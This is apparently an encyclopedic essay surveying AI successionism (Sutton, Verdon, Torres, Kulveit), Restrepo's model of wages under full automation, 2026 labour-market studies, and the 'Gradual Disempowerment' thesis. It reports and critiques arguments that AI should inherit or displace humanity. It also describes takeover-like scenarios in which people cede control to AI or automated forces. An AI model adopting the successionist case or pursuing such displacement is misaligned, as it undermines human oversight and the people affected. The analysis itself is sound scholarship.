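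Bernard Williams defended the bias in favor of humans in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better if they managed humanity or removed it. Williams thought a person who resisted them would not have to prove that humans are the more valuable species. For him, the only question left would be "which side are you on?" A successionist can answer that racists could say the same about their own race. Williams thought that racists have always had to justify their prejudice with false claims about other people, while helping a fellow human needs no such justification.

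### Sutton's argument from inevitability

Richard Sutton doesn't think people will get to choose a side. Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, gave a four-step argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025.

1. No government or other body speaks for humanity and can settle how the world should go.
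2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents gain the most resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to AI systems or to people augmented by AI, and he thinks people should be proud of this. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers can understand and deliberately improve what they make. Sutton regards the change from copying to design as a major stage in the history of the universe.

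The first three steps resemble the arguments of Vinge and Chalmers, and have the same strengths and gaps. The fourth describes how humans relate to other animals better than how they relate to each other. The cleverest people in a country rarely run it, because laws, money and armies also confer power. These restrain clever people partly because no one is clever enough to get around all of them. They may not restrain a superintelligence, but that doesn't show that the outcome is "inevitable".

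Even if all four steps hold, they show only that people will lose influence, not that people will die out or that anyone should be pleased. The inevitability of being replaced would not be a reason to welcome it, just as the certainty of death is no reason to welcome a murderer.

Sutton welcomes succession for a separate reason, the one Moravec gave when he called robots his "mind children". According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton asked the *Wall Street Journal* whether parents would want a button that turned their child off for doing the wrong thing. When asked if he could be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA."

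Parents don't want such a button, but courts and police deal with grown-up children who turn violent, and no ordinary child can kill everyone. Sutton's better point is that if people treat powerful minds as prisoners, those minds may have good reason to become enemies, so it might be safer to raise them well. That depends on knowing how to raise them, which is the problem Yudkowsky identified in 2001. Most people who object to human extinction do so because they don't want their children to die, not because they want to preserve human DNA.

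### Verdon's argument from thermodynamics

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Based Beff Jezos", helped start effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022. Its followers want to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible. The name parodies effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the best ways of helping others. Vox quotes Verdon calling e/acc a "meta-religion" based on "having faith" in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, and writing that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

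The drive is supposed to come from physics. When a small system exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T, the probability that it follows a particular path backwards, compared with forwards, is

P(backward)/P(forward) = exp(−Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat the forward path releases and k is Boltzmann's constant. If Q is ten times kT, the reverse path is about 22,000 times less likely. The physicist Jeremy England argued from results like this that matter with a steady supply of outside energy, such as sunlight, may tend to settle into forms that are good at absorbing and dissipating that energy. Verdon extends the idea to life, civilisation and AI, each of which finds and uses more energy than the one before. On this view, people who slow down AI are working against a tendency of the universe.

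The equation describes which changes are hard to undo, not which are good. A forest fire releases enormous heat and is almost impossible to reverse. Verdon could reply that a fire soon burns out, while an intelligent civilisation keeps finding new fuel. That does distinguish AI from a fire, but a galaxy of automated factories in which nobody feels anything could use as much energy as a galaxy of happy minds, and would be just as successful by this measure.

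Another objection, from David Hume, is that no description of how things are can by itself establish what people ought to do. People don't need urging to help along a tendency they can't resist, and if they can resist it, they need some other reason to help. The wishes of the people who resist come from the same physics as the computers.

A successionist can give a better argument for paying attention to the trend. The far future will mostly contain the values of whoever kept growing, and a community that chooses to stay small may one day be controlled by neighbours who didn't. Anyone who cares about the far future should therefore back something that grows. This is a good practical reason, but only if the growing thing would carry forward something worth having. Physics can't establish that, so Verdon still needs something like Faggella's conditions.

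### More valuable to whom?

Samuel objects that things are valuable only to someone, not from any cosmic vantage point, and that "we're valuable to us." If she is right, anyone who claims that an AI is more valuable than humanity has to say by whose standards. People can prefer humanity even though an AI might well prefer AIs.

Many successionists believe that some outcomes are better no matter who judges them. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, presents a careful version of this idea. It argues for handing over decisions to AI systems that reflect on ethics and revise their values when they find good reasons, because locking in something close to current human values would probably miss "almost all possible value". Past societies were confident that slavery was acceptable, and they were wrong, so it would be surprising if this generation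 had no moral errors left to correct. The essay also considers the worry that the moral truths these systems discovered would seem alien to people.

That worry matters because people could not easily tell a strange truth from a sophisticated mistake. The case for past moral progress also relies on later humans looking back and agreeing that it was progress, but after a handover, only the machines might be able to do so.

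Samuel's view doesn't exclude every successor. If value depends on what people care about, they can still care about more than themselves and one another, including their heirs. A dying astronomer may hope that someone finishes her survey, and many people would rather that happy strangers lived on after human extinction than that the universe were empty.

To illustrate a common attitude to replacement, a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Alignment and succession* imagines an engineered forest where trees have natural handholds and produce peaches or walnuts, glowing mushrooms light the paths, ticks don't exist and wolves never attack people. The contributor thinks this forest would be awesome, but wouldn't want to replace every forest with it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this attitude in an essay on conservatism, arguing that people have a reason to keep something valuable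 that already exists, even when they could swap it for something somewhat better. Cohen thought a large enough improvement could outweigh this reason, and successionists claim to offer a very large one.

In *Why I am not a successionist*, the AI researcher Nina Panickssery prefers a future in which our actual descendants spread to other planets, even if they do it more slowly and the total amount of good is smaller. Some critics reply that if she is glad that apes evolved into humans, she should also be glad if a computer ran an accurate simulation of the same process much faster. She can answer that being glad to exist doesn't commit her to repeating the process, which the apes had no say in and would have had good reason to refuse.

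### If the successor feels nothing

Faggella accepts that his argument fails if the successor isn't conscious, since consciousness is one of his conditions. The episode of his interview series with the British astronomer Martin Rees gives Rees's view in its subtitle, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". But it is hard to know whether an AI is conscious. As Moravec's operation showed, a system that sends out the right signals will report experiences whether or not it has any. An AI trained on billions of pages written by conscious people will be especially good at describing what it is like to see a sunset.

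If humanity gave way to machines wrongly believed to be conscious, the mistake would be permanent and, by the successionist's own standards, the worst possible one. Consciousness would die out while machines without it spread through the galaxy.

Bostrom's 2003 calculation about existential risk implies that someone who takes the cosmic view should therefore be very patient. If a successor could flourish for a billion years, spending 1,000 years studying consciousness first would take up only a millionth of that time.

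Successionists answer that people may not have 1,000 years. If the yearly risk that humanity dies out without leaving an heir is 0.1%, its chance of avoiding that for 1,000 years is only 37%. Developers who wait may also lose to developers who don't. These are reasons to do the research quickly, but it is still needed. At the same yearly risk, waiting 20 years would reduce the expected value by only about 2%, which would be worthwhile if it revealed whether the heir could feel anything.

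### Who may decide

The biologist at the drinks expected only some people to make the transition, and nobody at the symposium could claim to represent the rest. People may leave their own property to a robot, but not their neighbors' property. To be legitimate, human extinction would require the consent of more than eight billion people, who are very unlikely to give it.

Sutton would say that nobody decides, because no institution could. But individual companies decide to train particular systems, so "nobody is in charge" is a poor defence for them. Commenters on *Alignment and succession* make a stronger reply on the successionist side. They argue that ruling out every possible successor is also a decision that a few people make on behalf of everyone, including people not yet born and digital minds that might have existed. If the people alive now had the right to forbid all successors for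 ever, *Homo erectus* would presumably have had the right to forbid us.

This is a good objection to a permanent ban, but refusing for now needs much less justification than going ahead. If people refuse a successor this century, their grandchildren can reverse that decision, whereas nobody can reverse human extinction. Refusing still needs some justification, though, and "because we're human" may not be enough if the refusal lasts for millions of years.

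Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should prevent human extinction. If climate change or an incurable virus made extinction likely anyway, they think it might be useful to plan an artificial successor that could preserve and pass on that value. Panickssery agrees that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if extinction were nearly certain, but she objects to choosing one when humans could have survived.

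Faggella has also interviewed people who want something less final than the replacement of humanity. The episode *Joe Carlsmith* presents the successor as a wiser civilisation powered by AI. People could survive in such a civilisation, and possibly remain in charge.

### Torres and the TESCREAL thesis

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that journalists count too few people among those who want humanity replaced. Successionists such as Faggella say openly that machines should inherit the world. Torres argues that a much larger group also wants posthumans to replace biological humanity, perhaps quite soon, and that many in this group reject AI successionism. They want the posthumans to be extensions of themselves, so they hope for an obedient superintelligence that will let them merge with machines or upload their minds.

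Torres calls the larger group TESCREALists. The acronym TESCREAL, which Torres devised with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope to spread intelligence through the universe, Rationalists belong to the movement that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argued that the seven overlap in their members and ideas, share a vision of a posthuman utopia, and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They believe this vision motivates much of the race to build AGI.

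Torres's book *Human Extinction* (2023) distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears, from final extinction, in which it disappears and leaves no successors. Bostrom and other longtermists fear final extinction most. But if everybody uploaded their minds and the last biological human died, a longtermist might count that terminal extinction as a triumph. Torres thinks either kind would appall most people.

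Some of the people Torres accuses have responded. In a 2023 essay, Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, compared the thesis to a conspiracy theory and said that it ignored egalitarian transhumanists. The writer Ozy Brennan objected in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that the label lumps together people who disagree profoundly. Andreessen, by contrast, cheerfully called himself a "TESCREAList" on social media.

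Torres is right that absorption could end biological humanity as surely as the future Faggella expects, but it doesn't follow that everyone in the seven TESCREAL ideologies wants that. The Transhumanist Declaration would let anyone remain unmodified, and Yudkowsky wants governments to ban the machines Verdon wants to build. Torres can reply that unmodified people may not last long once posthumans run everything, despite any promises. That is a serious worry, but it doesn't support the TESCREAL thesis, which is about what a movement wants.

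### Why the view spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit asks why anyone would find the idea attractive. People who build AI, or whose friends do, may feel uncomfortable because they believe both that the work is exciting and important and that it could end humanity. Kulveit expects ideas to spread if they relieve this discomfort by letting people believe that they are heroes, that they are on the right side of history and that the future will be good. Successionism does all of this by turning the feared outcome into the goal. He considers it a less common solution than telling oneself that the good guys should build powerful AI first, or that the risk is not that high.

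Explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. Fear of death could explain equally well why other people reject successionism. But Kulveit's account gives outsiders a reason to check the arguments carefully when the people making them work on AI, as they would with a tobacco company's research.

His account also predicts that the pressure will be strongest among people closest to AGI development and will grow as AGI approaches. Panickssery has the impression that a large fraction of people in AI safety would accept humanity's replacement by a sufficiently good AI, and Samuel met a few such people on the balcony, but neither of them did a count. A survey could test the prediction by asking AI researchers and the general public the same questions. It would need to separate those who would choose to be replaced from those who, like Panickssery, would accept an AI heir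 only if humanity were almost certain to die out anyway.

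## Pascual Restrepo's economic model of a world in which machines can do all work

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo studies what would happen to jobs and pay if humanity remained but machines could do all its work. In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) concludes that people would still earn wages, possibly higher than in an economy without computers, but that labour's share of all income would shrink towards zero. He has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

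### Work that growth depends on

Restrepo divides the economy into tasks. If people put L hours into a task and firms put Q units of computing into it, the amount of work done is

X = L + Q/α

where α is the computing needed to replace one hour of a person's work. He assumes that engineers eventually find a way to do every task by computer, so that α is finite for all of them, and that the world's supply of computing grows without limit. He gives no date for either. For physical work, he counts energy as part of the computing and supposes that programs can control whatever machinery the work needs.

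Some tasks that machines can do aren't worth giving to them. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. If the amount of a bottleneck task being done doesn't keep increasing, either growth stops or the task's price rises without limit. His examples include growing food, producing energy, doing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without its price rising too far. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges, and suspects that academic economics belongs there too.

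Suppose only people repair the power grid. As the economy grows, the grid expands but the number of people doesn't, so repairers' pay keeps rising. Eventually an hour of their work costs more than the computing that could replace it, and the grid companies switch to machines. The same happens to all other work that growth depends on. People may still play in string quartets, because audiences might pay more for live music as they get richer without ever paying enough to make a convincing mechanical quartet worthwhile.

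Once machines do at least part of every bottleneck task, doubling the amount of computing can double how much of each task gets done, so output grows in line with computing. Human work, which used to multiply what machines could produce, now only adds to it, as a few more computers would.

### How wages can hold while labour's share collapses

A hypothetical economy makes only baskets of food. Each basket takes an hour of farming and an hour of planning. Replacing an hour of farming takes 3 units of computing, and replacing an hour of planning takes 1. A hundred people can do either job, and each works for an hour.

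Without computers, two hours of work make one basket, so a worker earns half a basket an hour. When computing is plentiful, 4 units of it can make a basket without human help, so each unit is worth a quarter of a basket. People then earn the most by farming, because an hour of farming saves 3 units of computing, worth three-quarters of a basket.

| Units of computing | Baskets produced | Baskets paid in wages | Labour's share |
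|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 200 | 125 | 75 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 325 | 75 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 2,575 | 75 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 250,075 | 75 | 0.03% |

Wages rise from 50 baskets to 75 and stay there, while the owners of the computers receive all the later growth. If half the workers in the last row stopped working, output would fall by about 0.015%. This small loss explains Restrepo's title. He writes that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed." He denies that this makes labour redundant, since people could still find paid work. But if redundancy means that no task requires people, they could be redundant and still have jobs.

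The real economy is far from the bottom of the table. Restrepo cites an estimate that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second. He treats one person's work as equivalent to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, which puts the work of 8.2 billion people at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. Computing capacity would have to double 13 to 23 times to match that, at which point labour's share of income could be no more than half. Restrepo also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would leave workers with less than one part in 10²⁶ of all income.

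### The wage ceiling in dollars

Nobody will pay a person more for an hour's work than it costs to have a computer do the same work. Suppose an hour of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second costs $2. If that is enough to do a person's job, she can't earn more than $2 an hour. If her job takes 10¹⁸ operations a second, the ceiling is $2,000 an hour. Both ceilings fall as computing gets cheaper. The last column below assumes that the price of computing halves every 16 months, the pace behind Kurzweil's latest figures.

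| Price of an hour at 10¹⁵ operations a second | Ceiling if the job needs 10¹⁵ | Ceiling if the job needs 10¹⁸ | Years until this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2 | $2,000 | 0 |
| 20 cents | 20 cents | $200 | 4.4 |
| 2 cents | 2 cents | $20 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 cents | 0.2 cents | $2 | 13.3 |

If an estimate of the computing a job needs is off by a factor of a thousand, the timing of its wage ceiling therefore shifts by about thirteen years. A worker's ceiling depends on the most demanding task she can do. An accountant who is also good at calming frightened children can work in a nursery when software takes over the accounts, and her ceiling is then the cost of a machine that can calm children. Workers in jobs that machines could do but don't must earn less than their ceiling, or firms would replace them. Hanson found a similar limit for copied minds, whose wages fall towards the cost of their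 hardware.

A lower dollar ceiling on wages doesn't always mean lower living standards. In Restrepo's limiting case, cheaper computing also makes goods cheaper, because computing does all the work that growth depends on. If every price fell tenfold along with the price of computing, $2 would buy what $20 used to buy. In his model, the price of computing measured in goods eventually settles at a constant. Before then, rents and electricity bills might not fall as fast as the ceiling, and a worker whose ceiling dropped from $20 to $2 could become much poorer.

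Better software affects wages in a similar way. In the basket economy, if programmers halved the computing needed for both tasks, an hour of farming would save half as many units, but each unit would make twice as much food, so the wage would stay at three-quarters of a basket. If they improved only the farming software, cutting the computing it needs from 3 units to 1, the wage would fall back to half a basket. Wages depend on how much computing a machine needs to do a person's work, compared with how much it needs to make the things that person buys.

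### Better off than when?

Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would produce as much as they used to earn. If the AGI economy paid them less than that, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if competitive markets already get as much as they can out of people and machines.

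"Before AGI" here means an economy with no computing at all, unlike today's economy. Suppose that machines in the basket economy have learned to plan but not to farm. With plenty of computing, the machines do the planning and all 100 people farm, so each hour of human work produces a whole basket and the farmer can keep nearly all of it. When machines learn to farm as well, the wage falls to three-quarters of a basket. People then earn more than the half basket they earned with no computing, but less than they earned just before machines learned to farm.

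Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), responding to Restrepo's paper in *Discussion*, object that it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They also cite evidence that wages have fallen in the past when automation took over workers' most expert tasks.

The guarantee also applies only to workers as a group. If half the people in the basket economy could only plan and half could only farm, and they had split each basket equally before the machines came, the planners' wage would fall from a half to a quarter while the farmers' rose to three-quarters. Restrepo expects the transition to be gradual if a shortage of computing holds automation back. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, a worker's wage could fall suddenly when software arrives that can do their last task.

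Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, seem to disagree with Restrepo, because wages in their model collapse once machines can do everything. They rank small tasks by how much computing each one takes, and let a frontier of automation move up the ranking. Automation makes workers more productive but also replaces them, so wages first rise and then fall. Investment in more machines can raise wages again as long as some tasks still need people. Simulations of four scenarios gave very different results:

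| Scenario | How far automation goes | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over a constant fraction of tasks each period, but some always remain | They rise forever |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within five years | They collapse sooner |
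| A large burst of automation | Machines soon do many tasks, but a long tail of harder ones remains | They collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

The two models are more alike than these results suggest. In both, people in a fully automated economy earn what it would cost to replace them with machines. Korinek and Suh measure how far wages fall from the high level they reach while a few tasks still require people, whereas Restrepo compares wages after full automation with wages in a world that never had computers. Korinek and Suh's comparison matters more to somebody who already has a job.

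### Whether this is a singularity

Restrepo's model has no singularity, because ideas get harder to find even when machines do all the scientific research. If computing power grows at a rate g and β measures how quickly discoveries become harder, output grows at g(1 + 1/β). With g at 30% a year and β at 2, the economy would grow at a steady 45% a year.

This depends on his assumption that computing grows at a rate that nothing else in the model affects. But a richer and more technically advanced society could build computers faster. If people put a fixed share of output into new computing at a constant cost, Restrepo's equations would give explosive growth for any value of β. In the growth equation discussed under Vinge, φ would approach 1 + 1/(1 + β), or about 1.33 when β is 2. Korinek and Suh also find that automating enough research can, in theory, produce a growth singularity.

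Limits on energy and materials would eventually stop such an explosion, and computing may not keep up its present growth. Thompson and colleagues note that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although the specialised chips used for AI kept improving for longer. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect output after full automation to grow about as fast as computing has under Moore's law, which they put at 20–30% a year. They too think people would find work only while their labour cost less than machines.

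### Comparative advantage and the horses

Many economists doubt that better machines would leave people without well-paid work. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Smith (2024) bases this view on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can do 100 tax returns or 10 haircuts, while a barber can do one tax return or two haircuts. The machine gives up ten tax returns for every haircut, but the barber gives up only half a return, so it makes sense for the machine to do taxes and the barber to cut hair. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies this to medicine. A radiologist would still talk to patients, because the computing power needed for the conversation could diagnose thousands of other scans.

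This works while there are more scans than computers to read them, but Restrepo replies that computing keeps growing. Once machines have done all the tax returns people want, the next machine can cut hair. If it costs $2 an hour to run and gives ten haircuts in that time, a haircut costs 20 cents, and a barber who gives two an hour can't earn more than 40 cents an hour. He still has a job and a comparative advantage in cutting hair. Comparative advantage explains why people would have something to sell, but it doesn't set a minimum price for it. Restrepo points out that trade theory has always allowed for this, since a large enough country can make both goods and set their relative price.

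Smith accepts part of this. In the introduction to a later repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he wrote that he had only claimed people could always have such jobs, not that they definitely would.

Horses show what can happen when the price of labour falls too low. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs, and presumably had some comparative advantage over tractors, but their work was worth less than their food and care, so farmers stopped breeding them. *What about the horses* calls this one of the most common objections to the claim that human labour would still be worth something after AGI. *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that the same could happen to people, because no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above a given level. A reader's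 comment on *What about the horses* adds that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another AI worker takes about 20 minutes.

The comparison with horses challenges Restrepo's model most on land and energy. In his proof about wages, workers can leave for a zone without AI, but they would need land there to grow food. Suppose that a field yields $10,000 worth of food a year, and a company would pay $50,000 a year to cover it with solar panels for a data centre. A family that owns the field can lease it to the company and buy food, but a family that rents it will lose it, even though they farm as well as ever. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) considers it highly plausible that wages will fall that low in the long run, because investment can't increase the supply of fundamental resources like land.

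Restrepo admits that his proof fails if output depends on scarce resources other than computing and human skill. He expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and says that even if it didn't, the total of wages and rents would still rise. "We own these other factors just as we own labor," he writes. But most people own their labour and very little farmland, so even if the total rose, the result could be disastrous for tenants. Unlike horses, though, people can own assets, and someone with a field, a pension or a share of a power station could live well even if their wage alone wouldn't feed them.

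### Work that people want from people

Since the 1990s, machines have played better chess than any human, but people still pay to watch humans play. Thompson and colleagues make the same point about sport, where human struggle is a large part of what spectators value. They find it hard to imagine that any amount of computing could replace an athlete.

Restrepo answers that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch. He imagines a system that matches the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is always available, and asks whether a patient would still insist on a human. He also asks whether parents would refuse the best treatment for a sick child because a machine provided it. These examples are persuasive because patients mostly want to get better. The argument is less persuasive for sport, because spectators want to see somebody try, and a faster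 robot runner doesn't give them more of that.

Whether labour's share falls to zero depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If people always spent 5% of their income on things that only humans can provide, that spending would come to $500 trillion a year in an economy with an output of $10,000 trillion, nearly a hundred times today's. That is $125,000 for each of four billion workers. Labour's share would stay at 5%, and average pay would rise with output. Pay could be very unequal, because a few singers can entertain everyone, whereas a carer can look after only a handful of people. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, opens with a "relational sector" as one candidate for what will still be scarce.

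Societies could also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, enough such jobs can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything.

Restrepo's result would also change if machines could never do even one essential task, because growth would then depend on the people who do it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an essential physical task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes instead that the bottleneck is checking the machines' work, since unchecked AI agents can produce output that looks useful but isn't. This is a good reason to expect jobs for human checkers for some time. But if machines eventually learn to check one another reliably, checking becomes another task with a finite α.

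### Who owns the computers

In the last row of the basket table, an equal share of the computers would bring each person 2,500 baskets, while an hour's work would bring three-quarters of one. How rich people were in Restrepo's world would therefore depend almost entirely on what they owned. He suggests either taxing the owners to fund a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out what it earns.

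Both policies need a government that can make the owners pay. Thompson and colleagues worry that shareholders in AGI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then be paid less than their work is worth. Korinek and Suh examine slowing automation as another way to help workers. This can keep wages higher, but society gives up a growing fraction of the output it could have had. Restrepo also asks what would replace the sense of being needed that people get from work, which money alone may not provide.

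### The labour market in 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on how AI is affecting jobs. It uses monthly American payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, and compares occupations by how many of their tasks language models could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

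Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, not to help them do it. This fits the idea that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience. But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. In the summary they published with the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

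In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026. They used a national household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed. The two studies can both be right, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a warehouse job is missing from the payroll data for programmers but isn't unemployed.

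Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming also suspects that remote work is a factor, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found remains after they control for remote work.

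Results from other countries are just as mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that full-time employment of Germans aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations fell by 14%, from about 279,000 to 239,000, while total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%. It adds that the EU agency Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on young people across the 27 member states. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a sharper fall in permanent hiring of young people in exposed occupations in France, but no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. The Canadian pattern is almost the reverse of the American one. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that the hiring rate for young people fell from 4%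 to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in those most open to replacement.

AI has also had little time to affect employment. A US Census Bureau survey found that 3.7% of firms used it in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite estimates that nearly half of American workers have since adopted it, but those estimates include workers who only ask a chatbot to tidy up an email.

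None of this tests Restrepo's limiting case, in which machines can do every task and computing power far exceeds human brainpower. Today many tasks still need people, and computing power is thousands of times smaller than human brainpower, even on his lowest estimate for a person. Workers who lose one task can therefore move to another, and their pay can rise. "Computer" was once the job title of people who did sums. At the $2 price used above, a machine now does an hour of their work for far less than a trillionth of a cent, but they didn't have to accept that wage because employers still needed people for other tasks. Whether or not entry-level hiring falls sharply now, it can't show what would happen to pay if no tasks needed people.

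## "Gradual Disempowerment" and the argument that people could lose influence without a takeover

The economy Restrepo describes could make people rich if governments shared the income from the machines, but a government that no longer needed its people might have little reason to share it. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, brought a related worry to a wide audience in 2000. In 2025, researchers developed it into a detailed argument that people could lose influence without any machine seizing power.

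### The passage that alarmed Bill Joy

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) described a passage about a world where machines do everything better than people, which he found quoted in an early copy of a book by Kurzweil. In one version of that world, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better. Nobody hands power to the machines and the machines don't take it, but society eventually becomes too complicated for anyone to run without them. By then, "turning them off would amount to suicide."

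In the other version, a tiny human elite keeps control. It might exterminate everyone else if it were ruthless. If it were kind, it would give them food, hobbies and treatment for discontent, which would reduce them to "domestic animals".

The passage came from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in this reasoning. When Joy took his fears to the supercomputer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis seemed at peace with this, but people would also drift into dependence by getting used to each change.

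Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies, as the United States had given up biological weapons. He was thinking mainly of machines and organisms that could copy themselves uncontrollably. His remedy is less suited to the drift towards dependence on machines, because each step may be only a slightly better accounting program that few people would think of banning.

### Why societies have served people

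*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in six steps that people might not be able to stop such a drift even if they noticed it.

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
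3. As AI replaces the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards behaviour that harms people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so losses in one cause losses in the others.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or change what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

People have some influence because they are needed, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without them. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. You can buy a coffee in most towns because farmers, shippers and baristas want your money, and you have money because somebody wants your work. If AI does the work, companies may find it more profitable to supply one another's machines than to sell to people.

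Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and enforce orders. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German forces let about 70,000 demonstrators march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. A government with automated forces would not face this hesitation, and AI surveillance might let it stop a protest before it began.

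Beliefs and customs also depend on people to spread. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to competing species, so a belief that ruins its followers usually dies out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, have dwindled to a handful of members. But if AI systems could pass a belief to one another, it might keep spreading however much it harmed people. Something slightly similar happened after Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing went into the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company.

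People might lose influence and still be well off, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies had outbid them for land and energy. "Gradual Disempowerment" quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control in a way that leads to their extinction. That is his personal judgement, and the paper gives no probability of its own.

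### One country, three systems

Suppose a country automates nearly all its work, taxes all income at 40%, and pays out half of the new tax revenue as a universal income. For simplicity, the table leaves out household income from shares.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Tax revenue | 40 | 400 |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 3% |
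| Wages after tax, plus universal income | 36 | 218 |

Households have six times as much to spend, but they have lost most of their influence over the government. Before automation, a general strike would have stopped nearly all production and emptied the treasury. Now it would cost the treasury 3% of its revenue, and ministers could threaten to stop the strikers' universal income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution in general protects people's incomes by making people depend on the state, at a time when the state has less reason to look after them.

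The loss of influence then spreads to culture. Suppose voters want to double the universal income, and the companies that own the machines object. If the companies spend 1% of their income on persuasion, they will spend about 10 units, a tenth of everything the country used to produce. Much of the campaign could reach voters through the AI systems they consult about the news, their savings and their marriages. The government could regulate what those systems tell people, but then it would control what people hear about the government.

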